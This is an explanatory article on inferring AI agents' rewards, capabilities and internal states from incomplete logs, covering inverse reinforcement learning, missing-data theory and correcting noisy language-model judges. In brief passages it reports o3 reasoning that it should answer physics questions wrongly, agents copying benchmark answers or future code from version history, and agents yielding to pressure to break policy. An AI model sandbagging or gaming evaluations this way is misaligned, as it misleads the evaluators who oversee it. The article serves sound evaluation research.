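# Inferring reward, capability and internal state from incomplete records of AI behaviour

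## What is hidden, and what does a behaviour log record?

When an AI system works through a task over many steps, the log records the instructions it received, the commands it issued, the replies that came back, and usually a final score. The log does not contain the system's aims, its skill, or the state it was in when it chose each step. These are latent quantities, which an analyst has to infer from their effects on the log's contents. The methods for doing this come largely from economics, control theory and educational testing. Researchers now apply them to language models and to agents, programs that let a language model act through tools such as a file editor or a command line.

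The stored record is a behaviour log. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) counts any record generated by using an AI system as a log: prompts, the model's replies and reasoning text, tool calls and their results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. A log can also include task scores.

Here is a short, invented log. A coding agent receives a repository in which one of 42 tests fails because a function misreads dates. The agent's task is to fix the function without changing the tests.

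| Step | Action by the agent | Result in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests | 41 pass, 1 fails |
| 2 | Opens the file with the date function | Text of the file |
| 3 | Searches the repository's history for earlier changes to that file | (blank) |
| 4 | Rewrites one line of the function | File saved |
| 5 | Runs the tests | 42 pass |
| 6 | Submits | Score: 0 (fail) |

The result of step 3 is missing. The score at step 6 is wrong because the grading script compared the file with a stored solution character by character and rejected a working repair over an extra space. Someone who has only the log can see that the result is missing but not that the score is wrong. Step 5 gives them reason to suspect the score, but the grader might have run other tests. Real graders make this kind of mistake. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes one in GSM8K,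 a widely used set of mathematics problems, where the grading accepted 7 dollars and rejected 7.00 dollars for the same question.

### Reward, capability and internal state

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the analyst models the system as choosing actions to maximise the total over time. The log fits a reward function that rewards writing a working date function, but it also fits one that rewards passing the tests by any means. The search at step 3 is compatible with both, because an old version of the file might contain the answer and looking takes little effort. The second possibility is a practical concern. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents used the version history to reach a future state of the code they were supposed to write.

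Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function from behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control and the name to Russell in 1998. It also notes that econometricians, including Rust, had derived closely related equations from a quite different analysis.

Capability is how often the system would succeed at tasks of a given kind and difficulty, so a single run is weak evidence of it. The tools for estimating it come from psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits. Truong and colleagues trace them from the test theory of Edgeworth and Spearman to the item response theory of Lawley and Rasch, which relates the chance of a correct answer to the person's ability and the question's difficulty. With agents, it is not obvious what counts as the "person", because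 the model works inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies prompts, tools and feedback loops. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, warns that an ability estimated from such runs partly reflects the scaffold.

Unlike reward and capability, internal state can change during the run. Before step 3 the agent has no known fix, but afterwards it may have one and just be copying it out. Hidden-state models, such as the hidden Markov model, assume that an unseen state can change from step to step and affect the visible behaviour. Teaching software has long used a related model, Bayesian knowledge tracing (Corbett and Anderson, 1994), to infer from a pupil's answers whether the pupil has mastered a skill yet.

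All three quantities affect the same behaviour, so one can be mistaken for another. A system may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it did not want to pass. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well in physics and should therefore answer wrongly. Performing below one's ability on an evaluation, deliberately or on instruction, is called sandbagging. The standard methods mostly avoid the problem by making assumptions. IRL usually assumes that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants, and an item response model assumes that the agent is trying.

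### From the hidden quantity to the log

The usual formal setting for reward is the Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a distribution $D$ over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much later reward counts now. The agent's total, the return, is

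$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 that arrives five steps from now counts as $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which the system chooses an action in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The coding agent's state must therefore include more than the files on disk, because the edit at step 4 depends on what the agent read at step 2. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) defines the agent's local state as all the text it has produced and received so far. That text and the files together come much closer to meeting this definition. However, the same state then hardly ever occurs twice, so an analyst cannot simply count what the agent does in each one.

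Two models connect the reward to the log. The behavioural model is the assumed link from reward to behaviour, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses IRL in terms of such models. Under exact optimality, the agent always takes a best action. Under noisy optimality, which the soft Bellman equations formalise, the agent is more likely to take better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The observation model links behaviour to the log by describing which entries the logger writes, which it loses, and how often an entry is wrong.

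The same two stages serve for capability and internal state. Write $h$ for the hidden quantity, $x$ for everything that happened and $y$ for the log. Then

$$p(y \mid h) = \sum_x p(y \mid x)\, p(x \mid h),$$

with the observation model as the first factor and the behavioural model, together with the workings of the environment, as the second. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, write this out for a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a human worker, with a camera whose view is sometimes blocked and which cannot always tell a blemished onion from a sound one. For a run of $n$ steps,

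$$p(y \mid R) = \sum_x D(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t)\, O(y_t \mid s_t, a_t) \prod_{t=1}^{n-1} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $O$ gives the probability of each entry given what happened at that step. The sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that could have produced the log, so a run with a blocked view can still be used. If the blocking is independent of what it hides, the factor $O$ drops out at that step. $R$ appears only in the policy, so a log can provide information about reward only through the choice of actions.

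The formula assumes that the error in each entry depends on that step alone. The grading script in the example violates this assumption. If the agent habitually leaves an extra space, the script will fail it every time, and a hundred such failures provide little more evidence than one.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Hold the log fixed and let the hidden quantity vary, and $p(y \mid h)$ becomes the likelihood: how probable each candidate value makes the log that actually turned up. The prior $p(h)$ is the probability the analyst gives each value beforehand. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution over the hidden quantity once the data are in:

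$$p(h \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid h)\, p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(y \mid h')\, p(h')}.$$

Suppose we use only the score, and the agent is equally likely beforehand to be strong, solving 90% of such tasks, or weak, solving 30%. If the score is always right, a fail has probability 0.1 for a strong agent and 0.7 for a weak one, so after a fail the probability that the agent is strong is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. Now suppose the grader rejects a fifth of correct repairs and never passes a faulty one. A fail then has probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 for a strong agent and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 for a weak one, and the probability that the agent is strong is about 27%. The estimate more than doubles with the same log because the observation model changed.

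Both stages are assumptions, and either can be wrong. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data, and using Bayes' theorem does not prevent it. Skalse and Abate regard some misspecification as unavoidable when inverse reinforcement learning is applied to human behaviour, since a complete account of how people's preferences turn into actions would amount to solving much of cognitive science. Whether language models are easier to model correctly is an empirical question.

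### Wrong entries and absent entries

The example log has two kinds of defect. Noise is a wrong entry, like the score at step 6, and the analyst needs error rates to handle it. Missingness is an absent entry, like the result at step 3, and the analyst needs to know why it is absent. The standard classification of the reasons data are missing goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976).

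- *Missing completely at random.* The chance of a gap has nothing to do with the data. The logger loses one entry in a hundred through disk faults, and step 3 was unlucky.
- *Missing at random.* The chance of a gap depends on recorded values only. The logger loses results of history searches more often than results of test runs, but it always records which command the agent issued, and among history searches the losses are unrelated to what the search found.
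- *Missing not at random.* The chance of a gap depends on the unseen value itself, even after the recorded data are taken into account. The logger drops any result above a certain length without noting the length, and a search that finds an old repair returns more text than one that finds nothing.

In the last case, the blank is evidence. Suppose 30% of such searches find an old repair, and the logger drops 50% of the results that contain one and 5% of the rest. Given a blank, the probability that the agent had found a repair is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.035), or about 81%. An analyst who treats the blank as uninformative would still estimate the probability at 30%.

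The middle category, missing at random, is easy to misunderstand, partly because its name suggests pure chance. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) gives the exact condition. Let $g(m \mid y)$ be the modelled probability of the pattern of gaps $m$ when the complete data are $y$. The data are missing at random if $g(m \mid y) = g(m \mid y')$ for any two complete data sets $y$ and $y'$ that agree on all the entries $m$ leaves visible. Seaman and colleagues found that some statisticians require this only for the pattern that occurred, and others for every pattern that could have occurred. A log without gaps automatically meets the weaker requirement but may still fail the stronger one. Analysts usually rely on this condition to justify applying likelihood or Bayesian methods to the visible entries without modelling how the gaps arose.

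LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems, has results for 72 models on 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells hold a value because older models were tested on earlier, smaller versions. Under Rubin's definition, the empty cells may be missing at random if the analyst knows each model's release date and includes it in the statistical model, because the gaps would then not depend on anything unobserved. Without the date, the gaps carry information about ability. Stanford AIMS Lab says the cells are not missing at random, since newer models tend to be more capable, but that seems too hasty. The reason data are missing also matters in routine cleaning. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues drop empty and incomplete runs before analysis. This does no harm if runs break off by accident, but it makes the agent look better than it is if they break off when it is struggling.

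*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook section on missing data, offers two strategies for gaps that depend on the unseen values. One is to look for more data on what causes the gaps. The other is to repeat the analysis under several assumptions and see how much the result changes.

### What the agent saw and what the log kept

The blank at step 3, treated so far as the logger's failure, may instead have appeared because the search tool crashed and returned nothing. In that case the agent also saw a blank, the log is accurate, and the repair at step 4 did not come from that search. If the tool returned an old repair and the logger lost it, the agent may have copied the line. What the run shows about the agent's capability depends on which of these happened.

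The behavioural model should account for what the agent could not see, because a policy can respond only to information the agent has. The observation model should account for what the agent saw but the log omits. Osa and colleagues give an example of an observer confusing the two. A person walks round an obstacle that the watching robot cannot perceive, and the robot learns to make the same detour where there is no obstacle.

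The mistake also happens in reverse, when the analyst knows more than the agent did. Huang notes that an assessor's log may contain fault data that a benchmark never reveals to the agent. In one customer-service run he examines, a telecom agent reads that a line's contract has ended and restores the line anyway. If the agent had never seen the contract record, the same action would be evidence of ignorance rather than disregard for the rule.

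It is hard to establish what an agent saw because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider each supply part of the context. Sometimes the agent sees more than its testers intended. According to Dubois and colleagues, error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". This revealed to the model that it was being evaluated, and the testers found out only later.

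### Uncertainty that more data does not remove

Uncertainty about an agent's success rate is an estimation problem that more data can solve. A single run gives little information about the rate. At a pass rate of 63%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 runs and about half a point with 10,000.

But suppose the grader rejects correct repairs at an unknown rate $q$ and never passes faulty ones. If the agent's true success rate is $p$, the pass rate in the log is $p(1-q)$. A pass rate of 63% fits an agent that succeeds 90% of the time under a grader that rejects 30% of correct repairs, but it fits equally well an agent that succeeds 70% of the time under a grader that rejects 10%. This is an identification problem, because ten thousand more scores would give a more precise estimate of the product without helping to separate $p$ from $q$.

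*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) calls two parameter values observationally equivalent if they give the data the same probability distribution, and calls a quantity identified if it is the same at all equivalent parameter values. In the example, the product $p(1-q)$ is identified but $p$ is not. A prior does not solve this problem, because equivalent values have equal likelihoods, so no number of scores can change the analyst's prior odds between them. Data of another kind can help. If a programmer checks a random sample of the submissions by hand, the analyst can estimate $q$ and therefore $p$.

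Reward is even harder to infer from a log, because different reward functions can recommend the same actions. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, so no log of an optimal agent can reveal the scale of its rewards. The two reward functions introduced at the start, one that rewards working code and one that rewards passing tests, also recommend the same actions on tasks where the tests catch every fault and an honest repair is the easiest way to pass them. Even a million logs of such tasks would not distinguish the two, but a single run might if the task had a faulty test that only broken code could pass.

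## How are raw transcripts turned into data, and how large are the errors?

The models that estimate reward, capability or internal state take variables as input, such as whether the agent searched the repository's history or broke a rule. A person or a program has to read each transcript and assign values to these variables, and any mistakes carry over into every later estimate.

### From transcript to variable

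An analyst who wants to know how often coding agents copy a repair from the repository's history, as the agent in the example log may have done, first has to define the event. "Cheating" is too vague to label consistently, but two readers can agree on whether the agent displayed a later version of the file and then submitted the same lines. The definition can change headline results. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol that depend on how it scored cheating. The purpose of the analysis determines which mistakes matter. In a search for deleted databases, an example from Kirgis and colleagues, cases are rare enough to check every alarm by hand, and the main danger is a miss. A study of whether some behaviour causes failure also has to control false alarms.

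Next, the analyst collects the context, including the full instructions the agent received and the software that ran the test. Without the instructions, nobody can tell whether copying broke the rules. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which the model LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test, MMLU, because the evaluators had used different software. The paper's proposed record format stores who ran the evaluation, how they accessed the model and which settings they used.

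The analyst can then label the runs using a rule, human readers or a language model. A rule that looks for commands printing old versions of a file takes little effort to apply and is consistent, but it cannot distinguish copying from reading. Human readers can, but they are slow. A language-model judge can read thousands of runs using a rubric, which is a written decision procedure. Kirgis and colleagues advise starting with a broad question and reading transcripts to refine it into a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. People then label a sample not used to refine the rubric, and the analyst compares the judge's labels with theirs.

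Finally, the analyst relates the label to the outcome, starting by comparing how common the behaviour is in passed and failed runs. Copying that occurs only in failed runs cannot have inflated the score. If 60% of runs with a history search pass, compared with 40% of runs without one, the risk ratio is 1.5. This does not show that searching helps, because agents might search more often on easy tasks. Regression can adjust for task and model, but establishing causation requires something closer to an experiment, such as blocking access to the history in half the runs.

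### What log analysis has found

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks with a simulated customer, a database and a policy document. Using runs from 13 models, they started with tasks that almost no agent solved. Two language-model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key, and decided whether the agent or the benchmark caused each failure. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

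Faults were found in 25 of the 50 tasks: in nine the expected answer conflicted with the policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight there were database or grading errors. The benchmark's usual score, pass^5, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts at a task. Without the faulty tasks, the average rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the removed tasks. The judges looked only at failures, so they could not find faults that let bad work pass. The procedure was therefore much more likely to raise scores than to lower them.

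Agents with similar scores can also behave differently. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues also collect cases from other evaluators. In one, web agents found the dataset for the benchmark they were being tested on and copied the answers, which inflated their scores. By contrast, a scoring bug in the HCAST benchmark understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and installing missing Python packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10%.

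### The judge as a noisy instrument

A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a run in which the event occurred, and its specificity is the probability that it does not flag a run in which the event did not occur. Both can be calculated from the counts in the airline study, treating the researchers' own labels as correct. A team at Amazon AGI had also checked the tasks by hand.

| Labels compared with those of Kirgis and colleagues | Tasks flagged, of 50 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
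|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 92% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 96% | 64% |
| Amazon AGI (manual) | 24 | 80% | 84% |

Both language models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. The two human teams agreed on only 41 of the 50 tasks, so some of the models' apparent error comes from the human judgements they were compared with.

If the error rates are known, the flagged rate can be corrected. Let $r$ be the true rate of the event, $f$ the flagged rate, and $Se$ and $Sp$ the sensitivity and specificity. Flags come from true cases that the judge catches and from clean runs that it flags by mistake:

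$$f = Se \cdot r + (1-Sp)(1-r) = (Se+Sp-1)\,r + (1-Sp).$$

Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the event.

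Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12% of runs. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 runs, the judge would correctly flag about 75 of about 93 true cases and wrongly flag about 45 clean runs. If the judge had flagged 5% of runs, the corrected rate would be zero, because a judge with 95% specificity flags 5% of clean runs. Rare events are therefore hard to count with an imperfect judge. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%.

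### How wide the interval should be

In practice, the analyst estimates the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels. With $n$ judged runs, $m_1$ human-labelled runs that contain the event and $m_0$ that do not, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-r)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + r^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}.$$

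With 1,000 judged runs and 100 human-labelled runs of each kind, the 95% interval around 9.3% runs from 3.4% to 15.2%. If the error rates were known exactly, it would run from 6.6% to 12.0%. Judging unlimited further runs would only narrow the margin from 5.9 points either side to about 5.3, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Raising the number of clean human-labelled runs from 100 to 400 would instead narrow it to 3.9 points. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to decide how to split the human labels between the two kinds of run.

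*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses simulation to carry the uncertainty in its judge's error rates into its results. The judge, GPT-5.4, correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs of items and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, and each of 10,000 simulated rounds drew new error rates consistent with those counts. With very few labels, correcting for the judge's errors can produce impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

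Which runs humans label matters as well as how many. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced sample from each class. If that means 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs, the judge in the example would appear to have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 72%, instead of 80% and 95%. Flagged runs make up a much larger share of the sample than of the log, so the analyst has to weight each group by its share of the log before calculating either rate.

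*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that a scorer's measured performance can depend heavily on the audit sample. An automatic scorer labelled whether models made unsupported claims about invented cities, films and scientists. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with sensitivity, was 0.67 on a sample weighted towards difficult responses and 0.92 on a balanced one. The reference labels came from another language model, so these figures measure the scorer's agreement with that model rather than with people.

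### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's average over the unlabelled runs and adds the average difference between human and judge on a labelled sample. For a rate,

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \hat y_i + \frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (y_i - \hat y_i),$$

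where $\hat y_i$ is the judge's label and $y_i$ the human one, each 1 if the event occurred and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 unlabelled runs. In a random sample of 500 others it flags 12.4%, while people find the event in 9.6%. The judge is 2.8 points too high on the sample, so the estimate is 9.2%.

This works even with a poor judge, but a poor judge may not make the estimate more precise. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that with few labels the method is more precise than human labels alone only if the variance of the predictions is less than twice their covariance with the truth. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. With the error rates of the running example, 500 human labels give a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points alone,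 2.3 with the original method and 1.9 with PPI++. Matching the PPI++ margin with human labels alone would take nearly 900 of them.

The method requires that the labelled runs be a random sample and that the judge has not learned from them. Song and colleagues tested both requirements on 46,418 housing records with known prices. When they trained the prediction model on the same records they used for the correction, some nominal 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time. An analyst who refines a rubric on the validation sample also risks producing intervals that miss the true value too often.

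They then made labelling depend on the outcome, so the labels were missing not at random. Records above the 60th or 80th percentile of price became two, five or ten times as likely to have a label. Every method they tried, including ordinary regression on the labelled records alone, gave biased estimates of how price relates to income, night-time light and road length. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

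Log reviewers can create the same problem by choosing runs that look suspicious. Suppose the true rate is 9.3% and runs with the event are twice as likely to reach a reviewer. The event would appear in 17.1% of the labelled runs, and prediction-powered inference would estimate the rate at 11.3%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 9.3%, because selection on the true status alone does not change the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction for that reason when labelled and unlabelled runs differ, but it works only if the judge's error rates are the same in both groups.

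### When errors depend on the system or the task

If a judge has the same error rates for two agents, its errors shrink the difference between them but do not reverse it. The difference in flagged rates is $J$ times the true difference, so with $J = 0.75$ a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.5. Error rates that differ between agents can create a difference where none exists. Suppose two agents both have a true rate of 9.3%, but the judge's specificity is 95% for one and 90% for the other, perhaps because the judge tends to flag the second agent's writing style. The flagged rates will be 12% and 16.5%, and more runs will make this false difference look more certain.

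Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which a judge's errors reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates widened this false deficit to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. A shared correction divides the raw difference by $J$, so it enlarges the difference without changing its sign. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 points.

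A scorer's error rate can vary with the prompt as well as with the system. In Crayton's balanced audit of 288 responses, the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt, although the samples were small and a test did not reject the hypothesis that the rates were equal. A comparison of 300 matched pairs of responses gives stronger evidence. With the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing certainty that the model knew the answer appeared to raise unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. With the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points and its interval included zero.

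A second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even across providers. The counts from the airline study imply that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged six or seven of the same sound tasks, compared with about four expected by chance. Huang found a clearer case in 456 customer-service runs. A warning monitor and the benchmark's outcome check both flagged 161 runs, compared with 93 expected if the two methods were independent. They shared labels, however, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

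Some material is also harder to judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 open-weight language models sort pupils' science answers into five categories, and compared the results with expert labels. In their model, grader $i$ correctly labels response $j$, an answer to question $q$, with probability

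$$\sigma(\theta_i - b_j + u_{iq}).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the grader's ability, $b_j$ is the difficulty of judging the response, and $u_{iq}$ adjusts for how well that grader does on that question. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. On the hardest fifth of responses in one dataset, accuracy was 16.6% for Gemma-3-12B and 2.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are low partly because the difficulty estimates come from the graders' own failures. The pattern of errors is more informative. On hard responses, the graders increasingly chose "partially correct" for answers that were correct, contradictory or irrelevant. An average error rate would therefore be misleading for an agent whose runs are unusually hard to judge.

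Cong and colleagues also checked whether their method could recover known values. They simulated new tables of right and wrong labels, using the fitted abilities and difficulties as the true values, and fitted the model again. Over ten repetitions on each of two datasets, the recovered abilities correlated with the originals at 0.998 or higher and the difficulties at about 0.90. Because the simulated data came from the model itself, this shows that there were enough data to estimate the parameters, but not that the model describes real graders. On the real labels, abilities estimated from separate halves of the responses correlated at 0.99, while difficulties estimated from separate halves of the graders correlated at 0.79. The difficulty estimates are less stable because each is based on at most 17 judgements.

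## How is a reward computed from behaviour?

Suppose an analyst has labelled 200 runs of a coding agent and kept up to two decisions from each. At the start, the agent either searches the repository's history or stops. After a search, it either submits a repair or stops. It searched in 100 runs, then submitted a repair in 80 of those and stopped in the other 20. A method for inferring reward has to turn these counts into a reward for searching and a reward for submitting. Those rewards depend on the behavioural model, and the most obvious model, exact optimality, gives a useless answer.

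### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed policy is optimal and worked out which reward functions make it so. Let the reward depend only on the state, so that it is a vector $R$ with one entry per state, and call the action that the policy takes in each state $a_1$. The matrix $P_{a_1}$ holds the transition probabilities under that action, and $P_a$ holds those under some other action $a$. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. Under the observed policy the values are $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, and the policy is optimal exactly when

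$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0$$

in every state and for every other action $a$. In words, the observed action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. The same is true of any constant reward, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule that selects the candidate reward separating the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. With limits on the size of the rewards, this becomes a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently. But the rule is a convention, because nothing in the log shows that the agent's second-best action was much worse than its best.

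A second difficulty is that, in the 200 runs, the agent sometimes submits after a search and sometimes stops. An optimal agent does both only if they are equally good. If stopping is worth 0, submitting must also be worth 0, and by the same reasoning so must searching. The all-zero reward is then the only one that fits, and the analyst learns nothing from the 80 to 20 split.

### Matching features with maximum entropy

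*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) aims to match the agent's average return, which is easier than recovering its reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. In the example, the features are the number of searches and the number of submissions, which average 0.5 and 0.4 per run, so the agent's average return is $0.5\,\theta_{\text{search}}+0.4\,\theta_{\text{submit}}$. Any other policy with the same two averages has the same average return, whatever the weights are. This guarantee is useful for imitating the agent but much less useful for learning its reward, which Abbeel and Ng accept that their algorithm may never recover.

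Many patterns of behaviour can have the same feature averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread distribution over paths that still matches the averages. When actions have predictable results, that distribution gives a path $\zeta$ with feature counts $f_\zeta$ the probability

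$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. An imperfect path is now merely less probable, so occasional lapses no longer force the rewards to zero.

The computer fits the weights by repeated correction. It calculates the feature averages that the current weights imply, then changes each weight in proportion to the observed average minus the implied one. With both weights at zero, the three possible paths in the example (stop, search then stop, search then submit) each have probability 1/3. This gives an average of 0.67 searches and 0.33 submissions per run, so the first correction lowers the weight on searching and raises the weight on submitting. The corrections end when the implied averages match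 the observed ones. The resulting weights also maximise the likelihood of the observed paths.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips. On the other 7,403 trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a prediction based on travel time alone. The drivers' true reward is unknown, so the test measures how well the model predicts routes, not whether it recovered that reward. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later gave an exact algorithm for the model and reported that this algorithm learned rewards better than the approximate ones.

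### The soft Bellman equations

When the results of actions are partly random, the 2008 method needs an approximation that can treat a lucky outcome as if the agent had chosen it. Suppose an unreliable tool brings a reward of 5 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, while leaving it alone brings 0. The average reward for using the tool is −0.4. The 2008 formula weights each path by its probability times $e^{\text{reward}}$, so the rare success gets most of the weight, and the predicted chance that the agent uses the tool is 94%. An agent that weighted each option by $e^{\text{average reward}}$ would use it about 40% of the time.

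Ziebart's 2010 version, maximum causal entropy, removes this fault by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it knew when it made them. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the policy that results. The agent acts as if it maximised its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write the solution with an explicit temperature $\lambda$, the weight on that bonus:

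$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s)=\lambda\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}.$$

The first two are the soft Bellman equations. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. In the ordinary Bellman equations, $V(s)$ is the largest $Q(s,a)$ over all actions. The soft equations replace that maximum with a smoothed version, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

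The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent responds to differences in value. If one action's value is 1 higher than another's, the agent takes it 2.7 times as often at $\lambda=1$, about 22,000 times as often at $\lambda=0.1$, and only 1.1 times as often at $\lambda=10$. Multiplying both the temperature and every reward by ten leaves the policy unchanged, so analysts usually set $\lambda=1$ and read the rewards in units of log-odds.

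### The search-and-submit example

In the coding agent example, the temperature is 1, there is no discounting ($\gamma=1$) and stopping is worth 0 in both states. Working backwards from the last decision is easiest.

1. After a search, the agent submits four times as often as it stops. The odds equal $e^{Q(\text{submit})-Q(\text{stop})}$, so submitting is worth $\ln 4=1.39$.
2. The value of the state after a search is $V=\ln(e^{1.39}+e^{0})=\ln 5=1.61$.
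3. At the start, the agent searches half the time, so searching and stopping have the same $Q$, which is 0.
4. The $Q$ of searching is its own reward plus the value of the state it leads to. So $0=R(\text{search})+1.61$, and the reward for searching is −1.61.

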